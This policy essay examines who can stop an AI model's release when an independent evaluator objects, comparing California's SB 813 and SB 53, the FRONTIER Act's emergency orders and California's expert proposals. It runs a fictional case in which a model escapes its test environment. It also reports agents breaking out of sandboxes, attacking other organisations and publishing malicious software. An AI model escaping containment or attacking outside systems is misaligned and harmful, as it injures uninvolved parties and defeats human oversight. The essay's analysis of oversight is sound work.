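### Can a licence make weak oversight look strong?

Official recognition can make an evaluator seem more reliable than it is. In 1975, American financial regulators began recognising certain credit rating agencies. Ratings from those agencies brought legal advantages. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that the agencies were therefore selling "regulatory licences", which borrowers would pay for even if the ratings gave investors little information. In 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules.

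California states in a notice that registration is not an endorsement. It will be harder to say the same of the IVO title, because the state will grant it for demonstrated expertise. A customer who sees that an IVO has checked Corvid's model may not realise that the state set no safety level for the model to meet. Evaluators could reduce this confusion by printing the assurance level beside every conclusion, along with a list of what they could not examine.

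It is harder to establish whether licensing also reduces demand for stronger law, but California's experience so far suggests that its voluntary scheme has not. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), on November 18, ten weeks after signing SB 813 and AB 1405, Newsom released recommendations for the state to set baseline standards itself and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout development.

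But 2026 was an unusual year, with AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems and politicians under pressure to respond. In a quieter year, a legislator might point to the register of auditors and say that California had already dealt with the problem. Connecticut's pilot has some protection against this because it ends in March 2031. Legislators will have to vote again to keep it, and they will have an official evaluation to consult when they do.

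## Who can stop a release when an evaluator objects?

Suppose Alder, the fictional evaluator, finishes testing a new model at noon on a Monday. The model belongs to Corvid, which is now one of the largest developers. In 12 of 100 trials, the model got out of its test environment and attacked computers on a simulated internet. Alder tells Corvid that the model is not safe to release. But Corvid's main rival is launching a new model on Friday, and Corvid wants to release its own on Thursday morning.

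If Alder works under a voluntary agreement, only Corvid can stop the release. A company that follows the White House Accord would at least have a board committee to hear about the problem. Alder's contract determines whether anyone outside the company hears about it. Under terms like METR's at Anthropic, Alder could publish a warning on Tuesday, and some customers might hold off. Under terms like those of METR's June review at OpenAI, Corvid's lawyers could still be reading the draft on Thursday. Either way, Corvid can go ahead with the release and doesn't have to invite Alder back.

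Alder would have no more power to stop a release as an independent verification organization (IVO) under California's SB 813. The enacted text, reproduced on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site, lets a company release a model without any audit, so failing one has no automatic effect. Alder's annual report to the state would cover its methods and funding but not its findings about Corvid.

California's attorney general has some indirect power under SB 53. If Corvid promised in its published safety framework not to release a model that escapes its test environment, releasing this one would break the law. But Corvid could rewrite the framework on Wednesday and publish its reasons weeks later. The attorney general can also sue after something goes wrong, as Rob Bonta did in November over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous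 OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require Alder, as an IVO, to refer any finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk" to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The 72 hours end at noon on Thursday, a few hours after Corvid's planned release, so Alder would have to report before the deadline to notify the government before the release.

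The Secretary could then suspend or restrict Corvid's development, release or internal use of the model. For example, she could let Corvid release the model as a chatbot but not as an agent with internet access.

She would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement that the danger exists. Normally she would have to warn Corvid first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but she could skip this if the danger was too imminent and she explained why in writing. The order would take effect as soon as Corvid received it and last up to 45 days. She could not issue a second one on the same facts.

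To restrict the model for longer, she would need a final order supported by written findings. The order would last 90 days, and she could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at the time of renewal.

Corvid would have ten days to request a hearing on the provisional order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. She would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, but she or an officer she chose would also judge whether she had done so. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving her five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired.

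Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, Corvid could challenge the provisional order in court during those weeks only by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, not merely because she judged the risk differently.

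If the Secretary let the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, Corvid might never get ordinary court review, even though it had lost six weeks of sales and its rival had launched first.

Corvid would probably obey an order, because violations would cost up to $10 million a day and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. Corvid also could not avoid the order by adjusting and renaming the model, because an order normally covers modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs.

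Under the June discussion draft, an attorney general would go to court to stop a release, so an independent judge would decide first. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes without hearing from the other side, but would have to make sense of Alder's evidence in that time. The July bill instead gives the first decision to the Secretary, who has technical staff to advise her, and brings in a judge weeks later.

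### How imminent is imminent?

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, but the harm itself could be years away. Corvid would argue for the narrower, ordinary meaning of "imminent". In Policy Gradients, King counts it as a strength of the bill that the Commerce Department would intervene only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, but that restraint depends on judges, or the Secretary herself, choosing the narrower reading.

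Alder's finding might qualify on either reading if the model's attacks could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage. A finding that the model encouraged teenagers to harm themselves would not qualify, so the Secretary could not use this power to stop the release.

Nobody could force the Secretary to act on Alder's referral. She would have to send Congress a copy of any order within three days, but she would not have to tell Congress about a referral she turned down. State attorneys general who had signed up for Alder's reports and referrals might know about the referral, but they could not restrict the model under the bill. No one else in the federal government, including the president, could restrict it either, because the bill makes the Secretary's order the only way to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That protects developers from improvised orders by other officials,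 but it leaves the public with no federal backup if the Secretary is mistaken or unwilling to act.

### What California's experts recommended

On November 18, 2026, Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency prepared with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Hadfield. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and that independent bodies test models throughout development.

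The state would license those bodies and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. They would turn the state's standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a summary of reporting by Anadolu Agency. Alder would therefore have to give the state its full findings on Corvid. The state might also have chosen Alder to evaluate Corvid, since the experts suggest that California consider assigning evaluators itself.

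Officials could order an immediate halt if the evidence pointed to an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The loss-of-control ground fits Alder's finding better than anything in the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, because officials would not have to estimate deaths or damage. According to CalMatters, the power is for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

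The order would take effect at once, but Corvid could immediately ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat and lift it once the danger had passed. The emergency services office would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down a model, because a shutdown order is useless if they cannot carry it out. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a similar duty that would have required developers to remain able to carry out a prompt, full shutdown, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The bill also included outside audits.

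Several other recommendations would help officials find out about a dangerous model sooner. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The experts also recommend a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

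None of this is law. Legislators could introduce new bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The federal FRONTIER Act could also block part of the plan. Its July text would stop California from imposing its own verification and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The bill does not list shutdown orders among the subjects on which it overrides state law, so that part of the plan might survive. But a developer would probably argue that Congress, by creating one emergency procedure, had ruled out a second.

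| | Who learns of Alder's finding | Who can stop the release | How fast | What appeal exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Corvid, and the public if Alder's contract allows it | Corvid | Whenever Corvid chooses | None for Alder or the public |
| SB 813 as enacted | Corvid, and the public if Alder's contract allows it | Corvid | Whenever Corvid chooses | None for Alder or the public |
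| FRONTIER Act | Corvid, the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and state attorneys general who sign up | The Secretary | As soon as Corvid receives an order | A hearing before the Secretary or her chosen officer, then a court once she issues a final order |
| California's proposals | Corvid and state regulators, without redactions | State officials | As soon as they issue an order | A court, straight away |

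The European Commission has a comparable power under the European Union's AI Act. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer for refusing. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides what to do.

### Harm to outsiders

A contract between Alder and Corvid leaves out the people who most need someone to stop a dangerous model. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments in 2026, reached the open internet and attacked other companies and websites. METR reported in August that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured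 tests. One of those models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The owners of those systems had not agreed to take part in an experiment. A company that Corvid's agents attack cannot protect itself by choosing another supplier, and it has no say over what Corvid's contract lets Alder publish. That is the main reason to give a public official the power to intervene.

The attackers in these cases were models still being tested, so a power to block releases would have come too late. Both the FRONTIER Act and the California proposals avoid this problem by covering models still in development. But officials can act only on incidents they know about, and SB 53 generally requires developers to report incidents only when they involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, CalMatters notes, so a break-in that physically hurts nobody may go unreported.

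### When OpenAI held back

Developers sometimes hold back a model without being ordered to. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI shelved it despite strong competition from Anthropic and Google, so developers facing rivals do not always release.

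This is only one decision, and OpenAI made it after a summer of embarrassing break-ins, with politicians and the press watching closely. OpenAI was acting on its own tests, which it had no reason to disbelieve, whereas Corvid could more easily persuade itself that an outsider had misunderstood the model. OpenAI can also reverse its decision whenever it likes, and it can still use an unreleased model internally.

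An official would need the power to stop a release mainly against a developer that, unlike OpenAI, saw the same test results and released anyway.

### Mistaken stops

Evaluators make mistakes, and those mistakes do more harm when an objection can stop a release. Imagine that Alder evaluates 100 new models, five of which are dangerous. It objects to four of the dangerous models and ten of the safe ones. If officials stopped every model Alder objected to, ten of the 14 stopped models would be safe.

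They might still be right to stop all 14 releases. If each stop cost $500 million in lost sales and benefits, the total would be $7 billion. If each of the four dangerous models would have done $10 billion in damage, the stops would prevent $40 billion in damage. Stopping would cost more than it saved only if the dangerous models would have done less than $1.75 billion in damage each, on average. But an official who was wrong ten times out of 14 might lose her job before she could show that she had been right overall.

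A second assessment would help. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order one to check Alder's findings while a provisional order kept the model off the market. If the second team was as good as Alder and its mistakes were unrelated to Alder's, it would clear about nine of the ten safe models, but it would also wrongly clear about one of the four dangerous ones. Six weeks is long enough for this check, which is a good argument for a provisional order that lasts weeks rather than days.

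The Secretary could put the same restrictions on a company that had criticised the president, or ignore a warning about one that had donated to him. Written reasons and notice to Congress make this riskier for her. The provisional order is the weakest point, because the bill does not require her to publish it and almost entirely shields it from the courts. Letting a judge review it within a few days would reduce the danger of abuse with little loss of safety, since the order could stay in force in the meantime. California's proposal comes closer to this. Prompt review matters there too, because a governor can also have political favourites.

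### Rivals and copied models

An order against Corvid does not bind its rival. If the rival's model has the same flaw and nobody has tested for it, the public may be no safer after Friday, and Corvid will have lost customers because its model was examined more thoroughly. Officials would therefore need to check similar models quickly. The FRONTIER Act allows extra assessments of the largest developers. A smaller developer might have no IVO to test its models or refer them to the Secretary, even though her emergency powers would apply to that developer.

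Timing matters most when a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The Secretary could order Corvid to stop distributing them, but thousands of people might already have downloaded the model, and the order would not delete their copies. Officials who act only after the release therefore cannot fully undo it.

### Pressure on the evaluator

Suppose a 45-day suspension would cost Corvid $10 million a day, or $450 million. Alder's fee might be a few million dollars. Corvid would have a strong incentive to dispute each sentence of Alder's report, restrict what its staff told Alder, and look for a different evaluator next time. Alder might respond by calling the same test result a "significant weakness", which would not trigger the 72-hour referral.

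The bill pushes Alder in the other direction, because Alder could lose its licence if it misses a serious failure. But while the bill shields an IVO from most claims by victims of a catastrophe, it does not appear to cover a claim by Corvid that a false alarm had cost it hundreds of millions in sales. Alder would therefore run a greater risk of being sued for speaking up than for staying quiet. Congress could correct this by protecting referrals made in good faith.

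It also helps that an official, not Alder, makes the final decision. Alder can report what it found without having to judge whether the finding is worth $450 million. An evaluator that could halt a product itself would face even more pressure, and the courts would be more likely to object.

But the official may be too reluctant to use her power. The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first of its two crashes. The agency estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, as a House hearing revealed in December 2019, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, it grounded the plane only once China and the European Union had done so.

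The Secretary would face a similar choice on Wednesday. Corvid would be warning her about losing jobs and giving its rival the lead, and the only evidence against release would be Alder's 12 failed trials. A law could require her to answer every referral in writing within a day or two and send any refusal to Congress. She could still let Corvid release the model, but she would have to give her reasons before anyone knew whether Alder was right.
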